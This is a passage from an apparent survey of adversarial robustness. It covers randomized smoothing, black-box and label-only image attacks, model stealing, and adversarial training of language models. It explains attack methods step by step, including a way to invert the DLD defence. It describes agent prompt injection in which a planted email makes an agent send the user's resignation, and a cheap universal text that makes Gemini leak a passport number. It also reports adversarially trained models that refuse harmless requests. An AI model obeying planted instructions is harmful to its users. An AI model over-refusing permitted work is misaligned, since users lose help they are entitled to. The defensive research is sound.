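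Suppose the model calls 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". The defender doesn't know where in the space of images the "cat" answers lie, so the guarantee has to cover the worst possible arrangement. For an attacker who moves the image in a given direction, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with all the "cat" answers on the side the attacker is leaving. No other arrangement loses "cat" answers as fast. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.)

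Only the noise along the attacker's direction now matters, and it follows a bell curve. For 90% of the curve to lie on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image. With σ = 0.5, that is a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image half that distance, at least 74% of the noisy copies are still classified as "cat". The vote can tie only when the image reaches the boundary, so no L2 change smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer.

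The general formula, given in *Position* (2025), is

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the example, r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network, and it holds even if the attacker knows every parameter. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change within the radius, so the answer may still be wrong.

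More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they rarely do, because noise also obscures the image. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to each colour value is half the range from black to white.

### How many samples does it take?

The defender can't compute p₁ exactly, so they estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If 180 of 200 noisy copies are classified as "cat", the defender can be 99.9% sure only that the true share is at least about 82%, which gives a certified radius of 0.45 at σ = 0.5. With 900 out of 1,000, the limit rises to about 87% and the radius to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 1.2.

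Zhang and colleagues say that smoothing typically uses 1,000 noisy predictions to produce one answer. Each answer therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation as a single prediction, whereas adversarial training adds no computation when the model runs.

Certified accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under actual attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which used 200 samples per certificate, reports accuracy under transfer attacks up to 30 points above the certified figure. It attributes the gap to the certificate's cautious estimate, but part of the gap could equally come from the attacks, since transfer attacks are weaker than direct ones.

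### Certified accuracy, and changes measured in other ways

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and is guaranteed to keep labelling correctly under any change up to a stated size. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet in 2019 for L2 changes of up to 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

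Other kinds of noise give guarantees for L1 changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | L1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, earlier method | 60.4% | 38.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Uniform noise, earlier method | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Uniform noise, Laplace-bridged | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

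The earlier methods in this table used networks trained on noisy images. Without that training, smoothing with uniform noise certified only 10.2% at a radius of 0.5, no better than guessing among ten classes. The Laplace-bridged method treats the network as linear around each image and calculates how noise passes through it, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Its accuracy is much higher, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is, and deep networks can be far from linear even over short distances. The last row is therefore not the same kind of proof as the other two. All these radii are small compared with the L1 budget of 12 in the attack tests described earlier.

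*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes extensions of smoothing that cover changes to a limited number of input values, as well as rotations and shifts. It also cites a finding that smoothing shrinks the regions belonging to some classes, which can make accuracy uneven across classes.

Gaussian smoothing is a poor fit for the L∞ budgets that most image research uses. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. To certify that distance at σ = 0.5, the model would have to give the same answer for 99.975% of the noisy copies. The problem is much worse for large pictures, because small changes to more values add up to a longer distance. On ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255 moves the picture an L2 distance of about 6.1, or twelve standard deviations at σ = 0.5. To certify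 one picture at that distance, a defender would need more than 10³⁴ noisy copies, all classified the same way.

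## Should a deployed model return probabilities or only its answer?

A defender who lacks the resources to retrain a model, or to run it a thousand times for each answer, can still choose what it returns. Returning only the predicted class withholds the probabilities that many attacks use. This usually makes an attack take more work but seldom prevents it, because attackers can learn a lot from the answers alone.

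Returning only the answer also hurts honest users, who could otherwise use the probabilities to act on confident predictions and send doubtful ones to a person. That works if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 percentage points for an ordinary network and 11 for an adversarially trained one.

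Returning probabilities does not protect the model. In OpenAI's thought experiment about a picture of an airplane, the attacker uses them to see which small changes to the picture make "cat" more probable.

### Attacks that use scores

An attacker who sees a model's scores but not its parameters can estimate the loss gradient by changing one colour value at a time. Each step takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture, one for the original and one for each colour value, and more than 150,000 for an ImageNet picture. Researchers call such methods zeroth-order because they use only values of the loss, not its gradient. Trying random directions instead takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

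Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without a gradient altogether. For L∞ changes, their attack works like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset each of its colours to +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Otherwise undo it.
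4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the margin is negative.

Squares work well because each filter in a convolutional network processes a small patch of the picture, and a square covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead raised the average number of queries per attack on an ImageNet network from 73 to 339. On another network, the median attack took a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures.

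Gradient masking gives little protection against such a search. Mosbach and colleagues needed up to two million gradients per image to reduce the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing to 5.0% on MNIST. The Square Attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.6% with at most 20,000 queries per image.

### Attacks that use only labels

A small change to a picture almost never changes its label unless the picture is close to a decision boundary. Label-only attacks (called decision-based attacks in NIST's taxonomy) therefore start by finding the boundary. The Boundary Attack, an early method from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), tries random steps towards the original picture and accepts or rejects each one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says that it may need hundreds of thousands of steps.

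The rejected steps contain information that the Boundary Attack throws away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them to estimate a direction:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here x is a point on the boundary, each u_b is one of B random directions, and δ is a small distance. The value φ is +1 if the model gets the shifted picture wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Directions that lead to a wrong answer are added and the others are subtracted, so the average points towards the region where the model is wrong. Far from the boundary every φ is the same, so the random directions cancel. After each move, the attacker returns to the boundary by binary search along the line to the original picture. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.

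*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for an attack without estimating a direction. It shifts every colour value by the same amount, up or down, and looks for the pattern of ups and downs that reaches the boundary at the shortest distance. It swaps the ups and downs in one large block of the picture at a time, then in smaller blocks. It first tests each new pattern at the shortest distance found so far. If the model still gives the right answer there, the new pattern can't be better, and the attack rejects it after that one query.

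Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved on this with DPAttack. It takes its starting pattern from the frequencies in the picture itself, at almost no cost in queries, and then flips connected regions of that pattern instead of fixed blocks. These are results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

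| Attack | Attacker sees | Average queries | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | 73 | 11 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Label | 750 | 183 | 19.9% |
| RayS (2020) | Label | 574 | 296 | 99.8% |
| DPAttack (2026) | Label | 180 | 39 | 100% |

The limit was 5,000 queries per image for DPAttack and 10,000 for the others. Query counts include only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's counts cover only the fifth of the images that were easiest for it to attack. The studies also used different samples of images, but Liu and colleagues reran RayS and got similar figures, with an average of 522 queries.

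In 2020, hiding the scores meant that an attack needed about eight times as many queries on average. By 2026, the factor was about two and a half. This comparison slightly understates score-based attacks, which have also improved. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that the best of them use gradients from a substitute model and outperform the Square Attack. The best label-only attack in that benchmark also used a substitute model.

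Needing a few hundred queries does little to stop an attacker. The HopSkipJump paper notes that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, or 180 in six seconds. Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, and typically needed only 10 to 20 queries. In a separate test, Blacklight, a defence that looks for runs of similar queries, detected none of their attacks.

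Hiding scores adds even less to a model that is already robust. Chen and Gu allowed up to 40,000 queries per image against a TRADES network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.3% under RayS, which uses only the model's answers, 56.1% under the Square Attack, which uses its scores, and 55.3% under the best white-box attack they tried. RayS also showed that some defences were less robust than they had seemed. A network trained with feature scattering kept 70.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD but only 44.5% under RayS, even though RayS uses far less information about the model.

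### Training a substitute

All these attacks need new queries for every picture, but an attacker who uses a substitute model needs queries only while training it. Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind showed that labels are enough to train the substitute.

Their method doubles the training set in each round by making one new image from every old one. Six rounds starting from 100 images take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reduces the number of queries by doubling only for the first few rounds and then adding a fixed number of images per round. Three rounds of doubling followed by three rounds that each add 400 images take 2,000 queries.

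Once an attacker has a substitute model, they can build adversarial examples for any number of pictures without querying the deployed model again. Attacking 10,000 pictures with the Square Attack, at 73 queries each, would take 730,000 queries. Some examples built on the substitute will fail to fool the deployed model, but an attacker who needs many successes and doesn't care which pictures work would probably do better with a substitute.

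### Copying the model itself

An attacker may also want to copy the model, to avoid the fees that hosted services often charge for each query or to use the copy as a white-box target. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models hosted by Amazon by treating each returned probability as an equation.

Logistic regression shows how this works. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p:

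p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), so ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The right-hand equation is linear in the unknown weights. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the attacker makes three queries:

| Query | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |

An attacker can recover a whole linear model with d inputs from d + 1 queries, because the model has d + 1 unknowns and each returned probability gives one equation. For CIFAR-10 pictures that is 3,073 queries, the same number as one zeroth-order gradient step, because the weights of a linear model are its gradient. Neural networks give nonlinear equations, which the attacker has to solve approximately. Decision trees don't give such equations, but an unusual probability can identify the branch that produced it, which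 helps the attacker map the tree. Tramèr and colleagues copied trees hosted by BigML in this way.

An attacker who sees only labels can learn nearly as much, but needs more queries. In the example, the attacker can vary one input at a time, keeping the other at zero, and find by binary search that the answer flips at 0.5 for the first input and −2 for the second. So 0.5w₁ + β = 0 and −2w₂ + β = 0, which fixes the proportions w₁ : w₂ : β at 2 : −0.5 : −1. The overall scale stays unknown, but it affects only the probabilities, so the copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. If each binary search takes about 20 queries, the attack needs roughly 13 times as many queries as it would with probabilities for two inputs, and close to 20 times as many when there are many inputs. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues' attacks without probabilities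 needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Models are usually more confident about records they trained on, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can guess "member" whenever the confidence is above a threshold.

Without probabilities, an attacker's simplest method is to guess "member" whenever the model's answer is right. If the model correctly classifies 100% of its training records and 60% of new ones, and half of the attacker's records are members, this guess is correct 70% of the time. A better method uses a record's distance to the decision boundary, which tends to be larger for training records. The attacker can measure this distance with a label-only evasion attack such as HopSkipJump.

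*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tested label-only attacks against MemGuard, a defence that adds chosen noise to the probabilities without changing the answer. Without the defence, an attack using probabilities guessed membership correctly 88.1% of the time on CIFAR-100. MemGuard stopped that attack but left the label-only attacks almost unaffected. MemGuard doesn't fully protect the probabilities either. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes a re-evaluation by Song and Mittal, who found that simple measures computed from the altered probabilities still revealed membership. The leak comes from how the model treats its training data, so changing the training is the more promising remedy, for example with strong regularisation or differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record.

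### Rounding, shortening and adding noise

Rounding the probabilities affects users very little, but it doesn't hinder a patient attacker much either. In the logistic example, probabilities rounded to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.18 still give weights of 1.99 and −0.52. Rounding hides the most information when the model is very confident, since 99.96% and 99.99% both become 100%. An attacker can avoid this by choosing queries near the decision boundary, as label-only attackers already do.

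Returning probabilities for only the top few classes does more against copying. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes gives the attacker 999 independent equations per query if it returns every probability, but only four if it returns the top five, so the attacker needs about 250 times as many queries. Users lose the probabilities of unlikely classes, but few of them need these. Limiting the output this way does almost nothing against evasion, because the Square Attack needs only the top two scores to compute its margin.

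Adding fresh random noise to each response makes every comparison less reliable, for users as well as attackers. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results, but halving it takes four times as many queries. Some defenders add the noise to the input instead, which also makes labels unreliable near the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 91.1%.

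In 2019, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues proposed prediction poisoning, a defence against model copying. It alters the probabilities a model returns so that training a copy on them produces gradients that point in the wrong direction. They reported that this raised the copy's error rate by a factor of up to 85. Stronger protection requires larger changes to the probabilities that honest users see. If the defence leaves the top answer unchanged, the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the answers.

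### Misleading the search

Chen and colleagues' own defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), reports false progress. It divides the possible margins into intervals, for example from 0 to 6 and from 6 to 12, and reverses the order within each one:

reported margin = 2 × (middle of the interval) − true margin

If the true margin is 5, the model reports 1. A square that lowers the true margin to 4 raises the reported margin to 2, so the attacker rejects a useful change. The margin keeps its sign, so the answer stays the same. AAA also adjusts the scores to improve calibration. These are its results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

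| Defence | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 3.52% | 0.09% |
| Random noise on the input | 91.05% | 6.32% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 11.00% | 67.44% |
| AAA | 94.84% | 2.46% | 80.59% |

AAA beats adversarial training in every column and adds only about 15% to the running time. But the Square Attack in this test wasn't designed for the defence. When Chen and colleagues modified it to accept changes that raised the margin, accuracy after only 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then smoothed the reversal into a sine wave, and accuracy in the same test was 76.41%.

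Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke both versions with a simple tactic. The attacker lowers the reported margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and so on. Their own defence, DLD, cuts each interval into narrow bands. In half of the bands the reported margin rises with the true one, and in the other half it falls, so neither direction is reliable for long. They tested an ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, on images that it classified correctly to begin with:

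| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Input noise | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept some worse results | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept fewer of them over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues take DLD's lowest figure, 60.9%, as its worst case, which is too generous. The tactic that produced it is a weak attack, since it leaves even an undefended network with 58.1%.

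A better attack follows from DLD's formula. With the published settings, a true margin r between 0 and 6 becomes either 1.8 + 0.7r or 1.8 − 0.3r. A true margin of 4 becomes 4.6 or 0.6. Any reported value above 1.8 must come from the first expression and any value below it from the second, so an attacker who knows the settings can recover the true margin exactly and run the ordinary Square Attack. None of the four tactics does this. (The same is true of AAA's linear formula before the calibration step, since applying it twice returns the original margin.)

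An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the model's answer. Fu and colleagues say that DLD has no effect on these label-only attacks, and Chen and colleagues say nearly the same of AAA. In 2022, Chen and colleagues could reasonably argue that label-only attacks posed a limited threat because they needed thousands of queries. But DPAttack now succeeds on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries, on a similar network with the same budget of 0.05.

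DLD can also mislead users. If only two classes are plausible, a true margin of 5.9 means 99.7% confidence, but DLD may return a margin of 0.03, which means 51%. A user who relies on the probabilities to decide which cases need checking would be better off with labels alone.

### What log-probabilities revealed about language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, and each token it outputs is one answer. In early 2024 some commercial interfaces also returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Users could add a number, called the logit bias, to any token's logit, which helps when the output has to follow a fixed format.

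*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used these two features to extract the last layer of several OpenAI models. That layer multiplies a hidden vector of h numbers by a matrix to produce l logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than l, the logits can't vary independently. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five logits would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. An attacker who collects enough lists can count how many are linearly independent, which gives h, and then recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

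The interface showed only the top few tokens, so the attacker had to add a bias to each of the other tokens' logits to make them appear. Suppose a token's logit is 12 below that of the most likely token. A bias of 20 puts it 8 above, the interface reports the difference of 8, and subtracting the 20 gives back −12. The researchers used this method to extract the full last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack fell far short of producing a working copy, because the rest of each model remained secret.

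OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, which blocks the version of the attack that used both features and was about ten times cheaper. An attacker can still find a decision boundary by binary search, adjusting a token's bias until the model's answer changes to that token.

The paper discusses stronger remedies, each with a drawback. Removing logit bias altogether would break tools that use it to control the output, though a list of forbidden tokens could replace some of those uses. A provider could also make the model appear wider than it is by appending random numbers to the hidden vector, with weights too small to affect the output much.

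### Copying a language model from its text

An attacker can train a rival model without the original model's last layer by using the text that the original writes. A long answer supplies thousands of tokens as training targets. The attacker can also estimate token probabilities from text alone by asking the same question many times. After 100 samples, the estimate for a token with a probability of 30% is typically within about five percentage points.

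Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and trained on the results. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so only a very strict limit on each account would have stopped them. Anthropic said it was responding by using classifiers to detect such traffic, tightening checks on new accounts, and sharing information with other providers. These measures are based on patterns of use and don't change the answers ordinary users receive.

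Some providers also hide part of the text their models generate. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the original, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This resembles returning a label without probabilities. A student model trained on the outputs gets less to learn from, and users find it harder to check how the original model reached its answer.

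In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, a form of prediction poisoning for text. As the model writes its reasoning, the method favours tokens that would worsen a student model trained on them, and it is meant to keep the final answer correct. Students learned less from this text than from ordinary text of similar accuracy, but stronger settings also lowered the teacher's accuracy. An attacker who suspects the defence could have another model rewrite the reasoning, or keep only the final answers.

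## Do these defences carry over to large language models?

Adversarial training carries over to large language models, and developers such as Google and OpenAI use it on models they release. It lowers the success rate of attacks, often by a lot, but new attacks still succeed. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by any small amount, but a language model takes tokens as input, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens or add new ones. A small step along the gradient, as in PGD, usually ends at a point that matches no token. The attacker has to search over token sequences instead, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill twenty positions.

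Text also has no natural perturbation budget, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting the whole sentence can leave its meaning unchanged. Researchers therefore tend to fix the form of the attack, such as ten extra tokens at the end of a request, and let the attacker choose any tokens. Guarantees like those of randomized smoothing are hard to transfer to text because they cover changes up to a certain distance. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

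The harm is also different, because an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the model gives an answer that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Researchers usually use a second model to judge whether the answer is harmful.

When a language model acts as an agent, the victim of an attack may be its user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked an agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics doesn't prevent this, because a resignation letter isn't a dangerous topic.

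Defending a chatbot can also make it less useful. A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly robust but useless, like the small digit classifiers that gave the same class for every input. Tests of a defended chatbot therefore need to measure how many harmless requests it still answers.

### Training on attack prompts found by search

In 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call it the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks. Its objective has three parts:

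min over θ of E [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E [ −log p(v | u) ]

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the attack, y is a refusal and ŷ is a harmful answer. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model to give good answers v to ordinary requests u, which keeps it from learning to refuse everything.

In the min–max training of image classifiers, the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. In the version for language models, the attacker instead looks for the perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. This matches the threat better, but the training covers only the harmful answers that someone has written down.

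The second term needs a limit because its logarithm can fall without bound, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already improbable answer even less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate the loss and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They removed nearly all of the reward for lowering the term past a threshold.

R2D2 finds δ by searching for tokens to add to the request. Updating one attack takes five search steps with 512 candidates each, for a total of 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for the whole training run.

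The trained model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also short commands and it had learned to refuse that type of sentence. Common benchmarks had largely missed the problem because they usually present questions without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the refusals appeared mostly when that formatting was present.

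### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can follow the gradient again. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb every embedding in the prompt with a method much like PGD:

δᵗ⁺¹ = δᵗ + α · sign( ∇ log p(ŷ | x + δᵗ) )

They limit how far each embedding can move, in most runs to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real tokens, so no user could type them. A typed attack may add or replace whole words, which moves the prompt much further than the limit allows. Only experiments can therefore show whether training on such perturbations helps against real text.

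The method uses ten steps per attack, which take 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. A full training run took between 234,000 and 553,000 passes, at least 299 times fewer than R2D2. One update on a single graphics processor took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried two objectives. The first, CAT, is the three-part one above. The second, CAPO, compares the new model under attack with the original model without an attack. For each, it takes the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's. The loss is lowest when the new model's ratio is a set multiple of the original's, about 7.4 times at their usual setting. Going past this target raises the loss, so training pushes the model less towards refusing everything, and CAPO can work without the ordinary conversations.

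They then attacked the models with real text. In this table, the first attack adds tokens found by search and the second has another language model rewrite the request:

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | Success of added tokens | Success of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, ordinary | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr 7B, embeddings | 99% | 5% | 10% |
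| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, embeddings (CAT) | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, ordinary | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, embeddings (CAT) | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, embeddings (CAPO) | 90% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text puts the success of rewriting against R2D2 at 40%, not 60%.)

Training on embeddings protected every model against attacks that add tokens, but its protection against rewritten requests ranged from none to complete. Even an attack rate of zero is uncertain, because each rate comes from only 40 harmful requests. A model that fails 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 40.

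Perturbing embeddings didn't eliminate the unnecessary refusals either. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 exam questions in a conversational format, the ordinary Zephyr refused none, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the Zephyr trained on perturbed embeddings refused 217.

Two checks suggest that the robustness is real. Fine-tuning the small model Gemma with perturbations cut the success rate of added tokens by 52.5 percentage points, while the same fine-tuning without perturbations cut it by only 2.5 points. When the researchers removed the limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded against every model they checked, which is the expected result if nothing is masking the gradient.

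A version of the training that took one step instead of ten did even better on Gemma, cutting the success rate of added-token attacks by 62.5 points. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested this version only against those attacks, and one-step training of image classifiers also looked excellent until researchers tried stronger attacks.

### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train models against perturbations in their middle layers, which represent the input more abstractly than the embeddings do. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, leaving it there for attackers to bring back. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that this training would do more to remove the ability itself.

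Write the model as two parts, where f turns the prompt into internal activations and g turns those into an answer. The attacker solves

δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), ŷ )

and the trainer solves

min over θ of Σ L( g(f(x) + δ*), y )

L is the loss on the given answer, so the attacker pushes the activations towards the harmful answer ŷ, and the trainer teaches the model to give the harmless answer y anyway. In practice, the attacker perturbed four layers spaced through the network at once, and only at the positions of the prompt.

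To keep the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 useful, they penalised any difference between its predictions on ordinary conversations and those of the original model. The original model thus serves as a teacher that supplies soft labels, as in distillation, but for the purpose of preserving normal behaviour. They tested the result with six kinds of attack:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
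|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 100% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 99.8% | 61.3% |

The perturbations more than halved the remaining attack success rate and lowered the knowledge test score by 2.6 points. This run perturbed embeddings as well as internal activations, so it doesn't show how much the deeper layers contributed. The true success rates may be lower, because the judge model sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

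Training with perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2, which they ran on Llama 2, took 6,558 times as many. The difference in processor time was smaller, about 36-fold, because R2D2 can run many of its passes in parallel. Their R2D2 model answered 93.8% of harmless requests, compared with 42.5% in Xhonneux and colleagues' test. The two groups used different base models and different requests, and a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

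Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method against backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only after a secret trigger. Ordinary adversarial training struggles with backdoors because the trainer would have to guess the trigger. Perturbing the activations can set off the behaviour without the trigger.

### Does a larger model help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. For most of the tests, they turned the models into classifiers, such as ones that decide whether an email is spam. Success is easy to define on these tasks, and even tiny models do well enough at them for a fair comparison.

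Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it. On film reviews, an attack that added tokens fooled the smallest model nearly every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. In tests of three chat models with up to 7 billion parameters, *Risk Under Pressure* likewise found that the benefit of size depends on the attack.

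Larger models did consistently better in Howe and colleagues' only test of refusals. Their developer had already trained these models for safety, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example of such training.

In adversarial training experiments on language models of different sizes, each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, and the models trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers nearly always lose some accuracy. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each pass through a larger model takes more computation.

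Larger models were also more robust to attacks that differed somewhat from those in training. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of a text, they kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared slightly earlier, while small models kept less. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker has to spend when the defender trains for longer. For each model, they measured the computation needed to fool it on 2% of emails after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

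attack computation ∝ (training computation)ˢ

The compute an attacker needs grows in proportion to the defender's training compute raised to the power s. If s is 1, doubling the training doubles the compute the attacker needs. In every model studied, s was below 1, so attacks become more successful if both sides double their compute. At s = 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to train four times as long to double the compute the attacker needs.

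Larger models took more computation to attack, though, when adversarial training used the same share of their original training computation. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it, but that is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues also trained on attacks found by search. Perturbing embeddings or activations takes so much less computation that it might favour the defender, but they didn't test this.

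The formula compares how fast the defender's and attacker's computation grow, not how much each uses in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments has to run a new computation for every email. In one test on spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computation of the model's original training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used a tenth as much computation on each email as the whole of the adversarial training, so an attacker who targets more than ten emails at that level uses more computation than the defender.

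### Training an agent against an automated attacker

An attacker who finds one text that works against an agent in many situations can send it to millions of people, which spreads the cost of finding it. Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether an attacker could find such a text. Each test conversation contained private information, such as a passport number, and the agent then read an email or calendar entry written by the attacker. The attack succeeded only if the agent used one of its tools to send the attacker the correct information. The same text had to work across 500 conversations that the attacker had never seen. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences, finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

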